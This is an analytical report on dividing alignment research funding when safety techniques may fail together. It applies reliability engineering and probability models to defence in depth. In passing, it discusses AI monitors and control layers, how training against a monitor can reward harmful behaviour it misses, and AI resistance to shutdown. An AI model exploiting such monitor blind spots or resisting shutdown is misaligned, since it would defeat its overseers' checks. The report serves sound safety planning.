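# Allocating alignment research when safety techniques can fail together

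## What the allocation question is and the terms it needs

Alignment research is the search for ways to design and train AI systems so that they do not cause harm. No known method guarantees this, so developers combine several imperfect ones. The protection they get depends partly on how well each method works and partly on whether the methods fail under the same conditions. Funders and research leaders therefore have to divide limited resources between improving individual methods and making them less likely to fail together.

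Suppose a foundation has one grant left and two applicants. The first team works on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training shifts the model towards the outputs they rate highly. Many developers already use RLHF, and the team expects to make it noticeably more reliable. The second team works on representation engineering, in which researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then modify them. Suppose also that representation engineering is less reliable than RLHF today. However, it does not depend on people being able to judge a model's outputs. If AI systems start to produce work that human raters cannot assess, RLHF may fail even with the team's improvements, while representation engineering might still work.

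Some people in the field would fund neither project, or would at least see little urgency in the unusual one. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work and expected current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article disagrees with the optimists and calls some of the biggest problems far from solved. But even if Dalrymple's figures are right, a funder would still have to choose between the projects, since a 5% chance of extinction leaves a great deal of risk for a grant to reduce.

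### Techniques, failures and costs

An alignment technique is a method of training or design that developers use to keep an AI system from causing harm. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, analyze only these techniques. They exclude monitors that watch a running system and the governance controls around it, though they consider both useful parts of a wider strategy. This report uses "protection" as a broader term that covers alignment techniques, monitors and governance controls.

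A failure mode is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to protect. The condition may exist for years before any harm results. For example, raters may be unable to tell good outputs from bad ones. Dung and Mai distinguish failure modes shared by many dissimilar techniques from those confined to a narrow family. In AI debate, a proposed technique, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Debate may fail if people are as easy to persuade of falsehoods as of truths, but this weakness is specific to debate. A failure mode shared by many techniques is more worrying because it can remove several protections together.

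A shared cause is a condition that makes several protections fail at once, and engineers call the result a common-cause failure. Even protections that look quite different can have a shared cause. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority. Otherwise one corrupted sensor or map could defeat every safeguard that relies on it.

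Defence in depth means relying on several protections so that safety holds when some of them fail. It is often illustrated with the Swiss cheese model, associated with James Reason's work on accidents, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence on AI risks and safeguards, gives the example of infectious disease: vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together cut the risk of infection substantially. These measures act at different points, so a badly fitting mask does not make a vaccine less effective. Whether alignment techniques are separate in the same way is an empirical question.

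The safety tax is the money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe by a given technique. Dung and Mai illustrate it with the proposal to build only AI systems at the level of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but the proposal is useless as a safety plan because too many developers would decline to follow it. A distinct technique with a high safety tax may therefore add no protection in practice, even if it works well in the laboratory.

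Neglectedness is how little effort a research direction receives. Funders often take it as a sign that further effort there will yield more, reasoning that the first researchers in an area pick up the easier results. A technique that few people work on may still fail under exactly the conditions that defeat RLHF, so neglectedness does not imply distinctness. Neglectedness helps estimate how much further research would improve a technique, but the value of that improvement once other protections are in place depends partly on distinctness. A research portfolio is the set of research directions that a funder or a field supports at the same time.

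### The arithmetic of joint failure

The joint failure probability is the chance that every protection fails on the same occasion. If the protections fail independently, it is the product of their individual failure probabilities. Dung and Mai use this rule to show both the appeal and the weakness of defence in depth.

They begin with safety resting on a single technique that fails with probability 0.01, so the risk is 1%. They then replace it with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm occurs only if all ten fail together. If the failures are independent, the risk is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, the risk is 10%. In that case, the ten techniques protect no better than any one of them would alone, and the risk is ten times higher than with the original technique.

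The numbers are stipulated, and the favourable result depends on two demanding assumptions. The first is that each technique is sufficient on its own whenever it works. The second is that no condition, however rare, disables all ten. Suppose the ten techniques fail independently except under one shared cause, which arises on 1% of occasions and defeats them all. The joint failure probability is then about 1%, which is a hundred million times the figure for full independence and no better than the single technique at the start of the example. Adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would barely reduce the risk, but adding one that survived the shared cause half the time would halve it, even if that technique were otherwise poor.

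Perfect independence and perfect correlation are both unlikely, so a funder needs a quantity that covers the ground between them. That quantity is the conditional failure probability, the chance that a technique fails given that the other protections have already failed. For two protections A and B, whatever the relation between them,

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

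Independence is the special case in which the last term equals B's ordinary failure rate. When the two differ, the technique that fails less often can be the worse one to add. Suppose A is a widely used technique that fails on 10% of occasions, and B fails on only 5%, but only on occasions when A also fails. Together they leave a risk of 5%. Replacing B with a technique C that fails on 30% of occasions, independently of A, lowers the risk to 3%, although C fails six times as often as B. A less reliable technique can therefore be the better one to fund, and Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour techniques whose failures correlate weakly with those of the rest over techniques that fail less often but correlate more strongly.

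*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the product rule for layers that fail independently and says that, for generative systems, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". By the arithmetic above, a layer's worth depends on which layers are already there.

The same holds for improvements to an existing layer. The short reference article *Defense in depth* points out that where protections multiply, halving the chance that a threat gets past any one of them halves the total risk, however strong that protection was to begin with. The article draws on *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), which describes three successive layers of protection against extinction. Prevention stops catastrophes from starting, response keeps them from reaching a global scale, and resilience lets humanity survive those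 that do. The paper concludes that it is usually best to split a budget among all three. Because the layers come one after another, a threat's chance of getting past each is already conditional on its having got past the one before.

The halving rule can mislead when alignment techniques run side by side, because their conditional probabilities are not known in advance. Suppose the widely used technique fails on 100 of 1,000 dangerous occasions, and a second protection catches 70 of those failures, so 30 end in harm. A grant then removes 50 of the first technique's 100 failures. If those 50 are a fair sample of the 100, harm falls from 30 occasions to 15. If all 50 come from the 70 that the second protection would have caught anyway, harm stays at 30. So when a team promises to halve a technique's failure rate, the funder also needs to know which failures will disappear.

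### Diverse protections and diverse research bets

"Diversify" has two meanings in discussions of alignment research. It can mean running several protections on the same system, so that at least one holds when others fail. It can also mean funding several research programmes, so that at least one produces a protection that works.

*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) is mainly about research programmes. Nobody knew what advanced AI systems would look like, so Krakovna wanted different teams to work under different assumptions, which would make it "more likely that at least some of us will be right". One assumption is that future systems will resemble present ones. Researchers who accept it tend to run experiments on current systems, while those who doubt it have more reason to derive safety properties from first principles. Krakovna defended the controversial work of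 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as useful to the field as a whole because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from 2023, also describes a portfolio of bets. The company considers optimistic scenarios, in which existing techniques are already largely sufficient, intermediate ones, in which safety takes substantial scientific and engineering effort, and pessimistic ones, in which the problem is essentially unsolvable. It aims for research that would be of some use in each scenario instead of betting on one. In a pessimistic scenario, failed techniques would still be useful as evidence for halting the development of dangerous systems. When a protection fails on a running system, the people it was supposed to protect get no such benefit.

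The two kinds of diversity are easy to confuse because their arithmetic is similar. If three research programmes each have an independent 20% chance of producing a working technique, the chance that at least one does is about 49%. Once a developer relies on that technique, the remaining risk depends instead on how often it fails in use and whether any other safeguard works when it does.

A portfolio can therefore be diverse as a set of research bets but not as a set of protections, or the reverse. Two teams may start from opposed assumptions about future AI and both develop techniques that need human raters to recognise good outputs. One team's assumptions can be wrong while the other's are right, but both techniques could fail if raters cannot recognise good outputs. Conversely, a single company with one view of how AI will develop can build protections that work in quite different ways.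 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a plan for Google DeepMind. The company would first train the model not to pursue harmful goals, then surround it with monitoring and access controls that treat it as an untrusted insider in case the training has not worked. The plan rests on a few stated background assumptions, including that AI capabilities will not advance in large sudden jumps.

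Stacked protections must be compatible because they have to work in the same system. A portfolio of bets doesn't have this requirement, since it pays off if developers adopt the one approach that succeeds and drop the rest. Dung and Mai note that RLHF and representation engineering fit easily into current training methods, while debate assumes that a system acquires its capabilities and its alignment in the same process. Two research programmes could therefore both succeed, yet a developer might be able to use only one of the results.

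In an intermediate case, a developer keeps a technique in reserve. Dung and Mai give the example of training methods meant to produce AI systems that do not resist being shut down. If resistance to shutdown became a recognised and serious problem, developers could switch to such a method, provided someone had already done the research. A reserve technique adds nothing to the joint protection of today's systems. It also helps little if the problem appears too suddenly for developers to switch, or if nobody notices it.

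### From one solution to many layers

Defence in depth is an old idea in engineering but a recent one in alignment. Dung and Mai describe an earlier outlook, the "unitary model", in which researchers looked for a single, extremely dependable technique that would solve the alignment problem. Krakovna's 2017 essay moved away from this model by recommending many lines of research. It also touched on layered protections. She suggested that developers might directly specify some obvious human preferences, such as breathable air, while an AI system learned a broader concept of harm that also covered air pollution. This overlap would provide what she called "helpful redundancy".

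By 2023 the argument had turned explicitly to how techniques fail. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) holds that no single strategy should count as a comprehensive solution and recommends "multiple safety measures with uncorrelated failure modes". It also warns that many of the problems with RLHF are not unique to it, so measures with uncorrelated failures may be hard to find. Later statements of the idea often omit this warning.

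Large developers had made the layered approach their stated policy by 2025. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth as a core principle, meaning that a safety incident would occur only if every layer of defence failed. In an October 2025 livestream, quoted in *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*, the company presented safety as five layers, from the values inside the model to the systems around it. In April of that year, Shah and colleagues had already described Google DeepMind's measures against misuse as defence in depth. They also wanted separate teams to build those measures and to attack them in tests, to reduce the risk of "shared blind spots", a common cause of failure that lies in people.

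Individual researchers were moving the same way. In the 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda writes that he used to see studying the internal workings of models as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now doubts that this or any other current approach will achieve high reliability against AI far more capable than people, and he values interpretability partly because it can supply a "de-correlated signal" alongside other imperfect methods.

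Developers layer safeguards partly because single safeguards remain weak. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim supplement to the international report, found that developers were adopting defence in depth to limit the damage from individual failures, and that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, could still get past safeguards about half the time. The full report of February 2026 noted that several developers' safety frameworks refer to defence in depth, and defined the term as the use of multiple "independent and overlapping" layers. That definition assumes independence, which is likely to be hard to obtain according to the 2023 paper on RLHF.

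Research agendas have since been organised around the idea too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its 2025 predecessor followed a defence-in-depth model and grouped research into assessing risks, developing safe systems and controlling systems after deployment. The 2026 edition added a fourth area, society's resilience to failures and misuse, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was insufficient. An agenda arranged by layers helps a funder see which stage of protection lacks research. It helps less in choosing between RLHF and representation engineering, which belong to the same layer but fail under different conditions.

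## What reliability theory says about redundant protections with shared causes of failure

Engineers who design power plants and spacecraft have long faced a choice like the one between improving RLHF and developing representation engineering. They can buy a better component, or they can add another one that keeps the system going when the first fails. The general form of this choice is the redundancy allocation problem, in which a designer decides which components to duplicate or mix to get the most reliability from a fixed budget. *On Optimal Redundancy*, an early paper on the problem, worked out which spare parts to pack when the budget for spares is fixed. The same mathematics applies to redundant components in a design with a limit on weight or cost.

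Most solutions to the problem assume that components fail independently. Allowing for shared causes of failure can change the best design, and a funder can learn more from that change than from the standard solutions.

### The allocation problem and its usual assumptions

*Optimum Allocation of Redundancy Among Subsystems Connected in Series* (Bien, 1973) describes a system as a chain of subsystems, each with a necessary function. This is a series system, which works only if every subsystem works. Within a subsystem, several components may be able to perform the same function, and they form a parallel system if any one of them is enough.

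Suppose designers can choose among several types of component for each subsystem. A component of type j in subsystem i fails with probability qᵢⱼ and costs kᵢⱼ, and the design contains xᵢⱼ of them. With a budget of K, the problem is to choose whole numbers xᵢⱼ that

maximise R = ∏ᵢ (1 − ∏ⱼ qᵢⱼ^xᵢⱼ), subject to ΣᵢΣⱼ kᵢⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ K.

The inner product is the chance that every component in subsystem i fails. Subtracting it from one gives the chance that the subsystem works, and multiplying across subsystems gives R, the reliability of the whole system. *A BAT-based Exact-Solution Algorithm for the Series-Parallel Redundancy Allocation Problem* (2022) treats this version, with several component types in each subsystem. Designers can also look for the lowest-cost design that achieves a required reliability.

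*The Evolution of System Reliability Optimization* (Coit and Zio, 2018) distinguishes the problem of choosing how many components to use from the reliability allocation problem, in which the system's structure is fixed and the designer spends resources on improving its components. In a third problem, which combines the two, the designer chooses both the number of components and how reliable each should be. A funder who can either strengthen RLHF or add a new technique faces something like the combined problem.

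The standard problem is simple if only one function matters, such as keeping a model from causing harm. Multiplying failure probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the best buy is the component type with the largest −log q per unit of cost, where q is its failure probability. Suppose one component fails 10% of the time and another fails 30% of the time but is half the price. Two of the cheaper ones fail together 9% of the time, so they are a slightly better buy. Variety has no value of its own in this calculation, so the designer should spend the whole budget on copies of the better buy, apart from small adjustments to use up the last of the money.

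That conclusion depends on independence, Bien's explicit assumption that the state of one component does not affect the reliability of the others. According to Coit and Zio, early work also tended to assume that a component either works or fails completely, that conditions stay the same over the system's life, and that designers may mix different components within a subsystem only to a limited extent. The limit on mixing matters little if failures are independent, since variety then adds almost nothing, but it can rule out the best design if they are not.

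Large versions of the problem are hard to solve, and one standard test case has 14 subsystems with three or four component types each. A funder comparing a dozen projects could check every combination on a laptop, but would find it harder to get the right probabilities for the calculation.

### A model of the shared cause

Zio (2025) writes that leaving out dependent failures leads to "gross underestimation of risk" because such failures can defeat redundant barriers, and that modelling them is still a critical issue in the safety assessment of complex plants.

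Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, divides a shared cause into two parts. The root cause is the reason a component fails, and the coupling factor exposes several components to the same root cause. For example, two pressure sensors may both miss a dangerous rise in pressure because solids have plugged the pipe connection they both read from. The plug is the root cause and the shared connection is the coupling factor. The typical coupling factors he lists include the same design, software, staff, procedures and location, and he remarks that looking for them means looking for similarities.

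In alignment, if RLHF and a second technique both fail because people cannot judge a model's outputs, the root cause is the limits of human judgment and the coupling factor is that both techniques rely on it. Researchers can address the root cause by helping raters judge harder outputs, or the coupling factor by building a technique that does not need raters. Engineers often take the second route. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes the safety system of ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, as a dedicated layer that can put the equipment into a safe state independently of the routine controls. A fault in those controls therefore need not disable the safety system.

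The most common way to put numbers on shared causes is the beta-factor model. It splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part due to shared causes:

λ = λ(independent) + λ(shared), with β = λ(shared)/λ.

Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause.

The same idea gives the joint failure probability of two protections. Let c be the chance that the shared cause is present on a dangerous occasion, and suppose that both protections fail whenever it is. On the remaining occasions, which have probability 1 − c, each protection fails with probability r, independently of the other. The chance that both fail is therefore

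P(both fail) = c × 1 + (1 − c) × r × r = c + (1 − c)r².

A single protection fails with probability p = c + (1 − c)r, and the shared cause accounts for a fraction c/p of its failures, which corresponds to beta. With n protections of the same kind, the probability that all of them fail is c + (1 − c)rⁿ. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but c does not change, so adding similar protections cannot bring the joint failure probability below c.

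Engineers estimate beta from data, expert judgment or checklists. The checklist Rausand describes, from the international safety standard IEC 61508, has about 40 yes-or-no questions about topics such as physical separation, differences in technology and staff training. The answers give a beta between 0.5% and 5% for the units that process signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. The standard assigns these values to industrial hardware. They are not observed rates of common-cause failure, and alignment techniques may not fall in the same range.

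The beta-factor model also assumes that a failure affects either one component or all of them, so it cannot represent a condition that defeats three techniques out of five. More detailed models give a separate probability to each number of simultaneous failures, but they have more quantities to estimate.

### Improving a technique, adding one or removing the cause

Suppose two widely used techniques each fail on 10% of dangerous occasions. On 8% of dangerous occasions, both fail because the outputs are too hard for human raters to judge. So c = 0.08, and r = (0.10 − 0.08)/0.92, or about 0.022. The formula gives a joint failure probability of about 8.04%. Adding the second technique therefore lowers the risk only from 10% to about 8%, whereas it would lower it to 1% if the failures were independent.

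A funder can now pay for one change. Whether the research will succeed is a separate question, so assume that it does.

| Change | Joint failure probability |
|---|---|
| None | 8.04% |
| Halve r in both techniques | 8.01% |
| Add a third technique of the same kind | 8.00% |
| Add a technique that fails half the time, whether or not the shared cause is present | 4.02% |
| Add a technique that fails 90% of the time when the cause is present and half the time otherwise | 7.2% |
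| Halve c | 4.05% |

Halving r is real progress for each research team, since its technique then fails half as often in ordinary conditions and its overall failure rate drops from 10% to 9%. But this barely reduces the risk of both techniques failing together, because they rarely do so in ordinary conditions. Even reducing r to zero would leave an 8% risk that both fail.

The figures for new techniques come from multiplying the existing risk by the probability that the new technique fails when the existing ones do. Here, the shared cause is present on about 99.5% of the occasions when both existing techniques fail (0.08 divided by 0.0804), so the value of a new technique depends almost entirely on how it performs when raters cannot judge the outputs. A technique that fails on 1% of ordinary occasions but 90% of those with the shared cause has an overall failure rate of about 8%, yet adding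 it still leaves a risk of 7.2%.

Halving c helps about as much as adding the good new layer. More generally, when shared causes account for most of the risk, adding a layer with conditional failure probability f helps about as much as research that cuts the shared cause to a fraction f of its former frequency. A funder could use this to compare a new technique with, for example, research on helping people judge difficult outputs. That research would improve existing techniques and could be the better investment.

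Improving an existing technique can therefore rival adding a distinct one only to the extent that it removes the shared cause or makes the technique less vulnerable to it. If researchers changed one of the two existing techniques so that it still worked on half of the occasions when raters cannot judge, the joint failure probability would be about 4.04%, nearly the same as with a new layer, and there would be no extra layer to maintain.

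The advice reverses when shared causes are rare. Suppose each technique still fails 10% of the time, but c is 0.1%. The chance of joint failure is then about 1.08%. Halving r in both techniques lowers it to 0.35%, while adding a layer that fails half the time lowers it to 0.54%. The two options are equally good when c is half of (1 − c)r², the chance of a joint failure without the shared cause. This means the shared cause accounts for about 4.6% of each technique's failures if the techniques fail 10% of the time, and about 0.5% if they fail 1% of the time. So the better the existing techniques become, the rarer shared causes must be for reducing r to remain the better use of the money.

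Rausand points out that the beta model usually holds the total failure rate constant, so lowering beta automatically raises the independent failure rate, as if fixing a shared weakness created new separate ones. In the example, halving beta while each technique still fails 10% of the time gives a joint failure probability of about 4.4%, whereas halving c alone gives 4.05%. The difference is about 8% of the improvement from halving c, and would be about 17% if c started at 1%. Repeating these calculations with c and r instead of beta avoids the problem.

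For a technique kept in reserve, the calculation must also include the probability of switching to it in time. *A Bi-Objective Markov Decision Process Design approach to redundancy allocation* (2025) distinguishes components that are always active from those on cold standby, which sit idle until the active one fails and then take over with some probability. Suppose the technique that fails half the time is held in reserve, and the developer notices the problem and switches in time 60% of the time. The reserve then protects 30% of the time it is needed, so its conditional failure probability is 70%. The joint failure probability falls to about 5.6%, compared with 4.02% if the technique had been running all along.

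### What changes in the optimal design

Ramirez-Marquez and Coit (2007), in *Optimization of system reliability in the presence of common cause failures*, were the first to combine common-cause failures with mixed component types in the redundancy allocation problem. They built an optimisation model for each of three interpretations of how common-cause events affect reliability, since these events differ between systems. Their solutions supported the view that accounting for common-cause failures leads to different and better designs.

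*Heterogeneous redundancy optimization for multi-state series–parallel systems subject to common cause failures* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2010) covers failures that occur when a load such as humidity, temperature, vibration or shock exceeds what components can bear. The aim was to reach a required level of reliability at the lowest cost. In the paper's numerical example, common-cause failures again changed the best allocation, and mixing component types was a very effective way to reach the target cheaply. Because the example illustrates a method and does not survey real systems, it shows that mixing types can help but not how often it does.

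To extend the example, suppose a developer can afford three protections of equal cost. A type A protection fails 10% of the time, and a type B protection fails 50% of the time. The two types fail independently of each other, but 80% of the failures within each type come from a cause that defeats every protection of that type.

| Design | Risk if all failures were independent | Risk with shared causes within each type |
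|---|---|---|
| Three of type A | 0.1% | 8.0% |
| Two of type A, one of type B | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| One of type A, two of type B | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Three of type B | 12.5% | 40.3% |

A designer who assumes independence would choose three type A protections, which is twice as risky as the best mixture once shared causes are included. In the table, the benefit of variety comes from having one protection of a different kind. Replacing a second type A with another type B gains nothing, because type B has its own shared cause, and three copies of type B, the weaker type, are by far the worst design.

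Several assumptions behind such results carry over to alignment reasonably well, including the idea of a load that exceeds a limit. As AI systems take on harder tasks, the difficulty of judging their outputs resembles a rising load, and every technique that relies on human judgment may reach its limit at about the same point. The multiplication rule for conditional failures also carries over because, as a fact of probability, it holds for any kind of protection.

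The assumption that designers know the failure probabilities fits alignment poorly. A manufacturer can test thousands of valves, but nobody has a large sample of cases in which alignment techniques were tried on a highly capable and dangerous AI system. Even good engineering estimates can miss the worst case. Sakharov recounts an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider in 2008 that released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The flow was much larger than in the most severe incident that an earlier risk analysis had considered credible.

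Designers often respond to such uncertainty by preferring components with well-established reliability. Coit and Zio describe methods that look for both high expected reliability and low uncertainty in the estimate. Such a rule would count against novel alignment techniques, about which researchers know least. But a funder who only wants to minimise expected risk has less reason to apply it. Risk is proportional to a new layer's conditional failure probability, so adding a single layer for which that probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90% reduces expected risk by as much as adding one for which it is known to be 50%.

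Conditions in alignment also change more than the standard problem assumes. An alignment technique that works on today's models may fail on their successors, whereas a valve does not become harder to build as the plant grows more powerful. If the newer models' outputs are harder to judge, c rises while r may stay the same, and a portfolio that was sensible under the old values becomes too concentrated. The standard problem also has engineers choosing components from a catalogue, while a research grant may pay for a component that does not yet exist.

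By contrast, the model may be too pessimistic in assuming that failures are simultaneous. Rausand gives the example of several gas detectors in a humid room. The humidity makes all of them more likely to fail, but they will usually fail at different times, possibly far apart. Someone who tests the detectors often enough can find the first failure and deal with the humidity before the others fail. If alignment techniques weaken gradually as AI models improve, frequent testing could give developers a similar warning, but a sudden jump in capabilities would remove that opportunity.

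### When a single failure is enough

All the calculations so far concern parallel systems, in which harm occurs only if every protection fails. In a series system, the same dependence between failures is an advantage.

For two components that fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, let v be the covariance between their failures, which is positive when they tend to fail on the same occasions. Then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + v, and P(both work) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + v.

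The same quantity v appears in both lines. Positive dependence makes it more likely that everything fails, which is bad for a parallel system, and more likely that everything works, which is good for a series system. In the running example, v is about 0.07. If harm requires both techniques to fail, the shared cause raises the risk from 1% to 8.04%. If either failure is enough to cause harm, the shared cause lowers the risk from 19% to about 12%.

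Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, extended this result to any number of components. They called random variables associated if every pair of non-decreasing functions of those variables has a covariance of zero or more. Loosely speaking, better performance in one part of an associated system never goes with worse performance in another. The chance that associated components all work is at least the product of their individual chances of working, and the same rule holds for failing. Huseby and Dahl, in the University of Oslo course *STK3405*, show that a series system whose components have associated lifetimes is at least as likely to survive beyond any given time as it would be if the lifetimes were independent, while a parallel system is at most as likely.

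Parts of AI safety have a series structure, meaning that every part must work. For example, a monitor must notice a dangerous action and a person must then stop it. Similarly, if several developers each run a system that could cause a catastrophe, everyone's safety depends on every developer's protections. Using different techniques can increase risk in these cases. Suppose two developers each rely on one technique that fails 10% of the time. The chance of at least one failure is 10% if the techniques always fail together and 19% if they fail independently. If one developer switches to a different technique that fails half the time, the chance rises to 55%, assuming independence.

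Even as an additional layer, a distinct technique reduces risk less when several developers all have to be safe at once. Suppose two developers each use the two techniques from the running example, and the shared cause affects both together. The chance that at least one developer loses all protection is about 8.1%. Each then adds the layer that fails half the time. The risk falls to about 4.0% if the layer fails on the same occasions at both developers, but only to about 6.0% if it fails independently, because both new layers then work only a quarter of the time when the shared cause arises. With ten developers and independent failures, the new layer lowers the risk only from 8.4% to 8.2%.

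These figures assume that a failure at one developer is a catastrophe for everyone. If other developers or governments could contain the damage, catastrophe might require all of them to fail, and the system would be closer to a parallel one. Funders who disagree about whether others could contain the damage can rank the same projects differently even if they agree on every failure probability.

A single set of safeguards can also have both structures. Suppose ten layers can each block an AI system's action. Against harmful actions they form a parallel system, since one correct block is enough. For legitimate work they form a series system, since one false alarm stops it. If each layer wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions, independently of the others, the ten together block about 9.6%. They would block fewer if their mistakes fell on the same actions. Using more varied layers to make failures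 against harmful actions less correlated may therefore also make false alarms less correlated, which increases the safety tax.

### When extra layers do harm

In the parallel systems discussed so far, an additional layer is useless at worst. This assumes that the layer can fail without affecting anything else, which is not always true of real components.

Fault coverage is the chance that a system detects and isolates a failed component before the failure spreads. *Reliability of systems subjected to imperfect fault coverage* (Levitin, Ng and colleagues, 2013) explains that when coverage is imperfect, adding redundancy raises reliability only up to a point. *Optimal redundancies of parallel–series systems in irrelevancy coverage model* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds that too much redundancy can make a system less reliable, because the system may fail while it still has working spares.

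A simple calculation shows how. Let each of n independent components fail with probability q, and let a be the chance that the system contains such a failure. The system works if no failure escapes containment and at least one component survives, which gives

R = (1 − q(1 − a))ⁿ − (qa)ⁿ.

With q = 10% and a = 90%, a system with one component has a 10% chance of failing. Two components reduce that to 2.8%, but three raise it to 3.0% and four to 3.9%. With ten, it is 9.6%, almost as high as with one. Each extra component adds less protection than the one before, but the same chance of a failure that spreads.

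*Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems* reports similarly small optimal numbers. Over a wide range of realistic coverage values, with fairly reliable components, the best level of redundancy was two when each component had its own coverage and four when the system chose among components by voting. The optimum depends on the model, though, and Xiang and colleagues found that a more refined model of coverage generally allowed more redundancy.

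Whether an alignment protection can cause this kind of harm depends on what it is authorized to do. If an automated reviewer can only block actions, the other safeguards still apply when it misses one. But if it can also approve actions so that they skip later checks, a single mistaken approval could bypass all the other safeguards. A funder assessing a new protection would therefore want to know how its failure would affect the rest of the system, as well as how often it fails.

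People can also spread a failure from one layer to another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at US nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) argued that more guards might reduce security for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, in which an added element creates a new way for the whole system to fail. For example, a new guard might be working for the attackers. The second is social shirking, in which guards take less care because they expect others to do the job. The third is overcompensation, in which an organisation that feels safer takes more risks.

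Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as its guard force grew. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how large its effect is in a real organisation. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, added further ways in which a larger force could become weaker, such as guards feeling less like valued members of a team, and cited some interview evidence that these effects had occurred at some US plants. But Bunn also stressed, as Sagan had acknowledged, that such arguments show only that the size of the force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

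The multiplication rule gives a rough test of when carelessness outweighs the benefit of adding a layer. A layer that fails 50% of the time when all the other protections fail lowers the overall risk unless its presence at least doubles the chance of those other protections failing together. For a layer that fails 90% of the time under the same conditions, a relative increase of just over 11% in that chance, caused by developers relaxing, would cancel the benefit. Carelessness is therefore a stronger objection to layers that add little than to distinct ones, provided developers can tell which is which. If they mistake a weak layer for a strong one, adding it may leave the overall risk higher than before.

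Layers can interfere with one another even when no one becomes careless. *Reliability optimization of a redundant system with failure dependencies* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2007) notes that adding redundancy can change how a system is configured, for example by redistributing the load among its components. A similar problem could arise if a developer used a monitor's verdicts to train the model. Training would reward any behaviour that satisfied the monitor, including harmful behaviour that the monitor did not recognise. The training method and the monitor would then share a weakness that they had not shared before, and c would rise. Any earlier estimate of the monitor's conditional failure probability would no longer apply, even if the monitor had not changed.

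## What the economics of research says about funding several approaches at once

The reliability calculations treated a new protection as something a funder can buy, but a research grant pays only for an attempt. The funded programme may produce nothing that works. Even if it succeeds, developers may never deploy the result because it costs too much, doesn't fit their training methods or arrives too late. One advantage of funding research over buying components is that early results help the funder decide which programmes to expand and which to stop.

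Let s be the chance that a programme produces a working technique, and d the chance that developers deploy the technique if it works. Let q be the technique's conditional failure probability. With probability sd, the technique comes into use and multiplies the existing risk by q. Otherwise the risk stays the same. On average, the programme multiplies the risk by

(1 − sd) + sdq = 1 − sd(1 − q).

Suppose s is 20% and both d and q are 50%. The technique would halve the risk if developers were already using it, but a grant to develop it removes only 5% of the risk on average. Suppose also that an equally costly programme is certain to remove 10% of the shared cause that defeats the existing techniques. In the earlier example, where two techniques fail together on 8.04% of dangerous occasions, the grant lowers the expected risk to 7.64% and the work on the shared cause lowers it to 7.24%, so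 the funder should choose the work on the shared cause. The grant would match it if the new technique had a 40% chance of being developed successfully, were certain to be deployed, or always worked when the others failed.

A method that does well in the laboratory can fail to improve a production model. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine AI agents working in parallel on a standard alignment problem, training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it closes between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% in five days. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was half a point, within the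 noise. The researchers suspected that they had not found the right way to draw out what the larger model knew, so the idea may still have promise. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on later work in which automated researchers reduced alignment failures, but it had not tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A funder who estimates s from benchmark scores should therefore allow for failed transfer when estimating d.

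Funding two such programmes gives a 36% chance of at least one success if their outcomes are independent, and 20% if they always succeed or fail together. How much this matters depends on whether developers can use both results. If they would use only one, the two programmes remove an average of 9% of the risk when their outcomes are independent and 5% when they succeed or fail together. If developers can run both techniques, decide on each separately, and the techniques fail independently in use, the average reductions are 9.75% and 8.75%. Correlated success matters much less in that case because the second technique adds protection when both programmes succeed.

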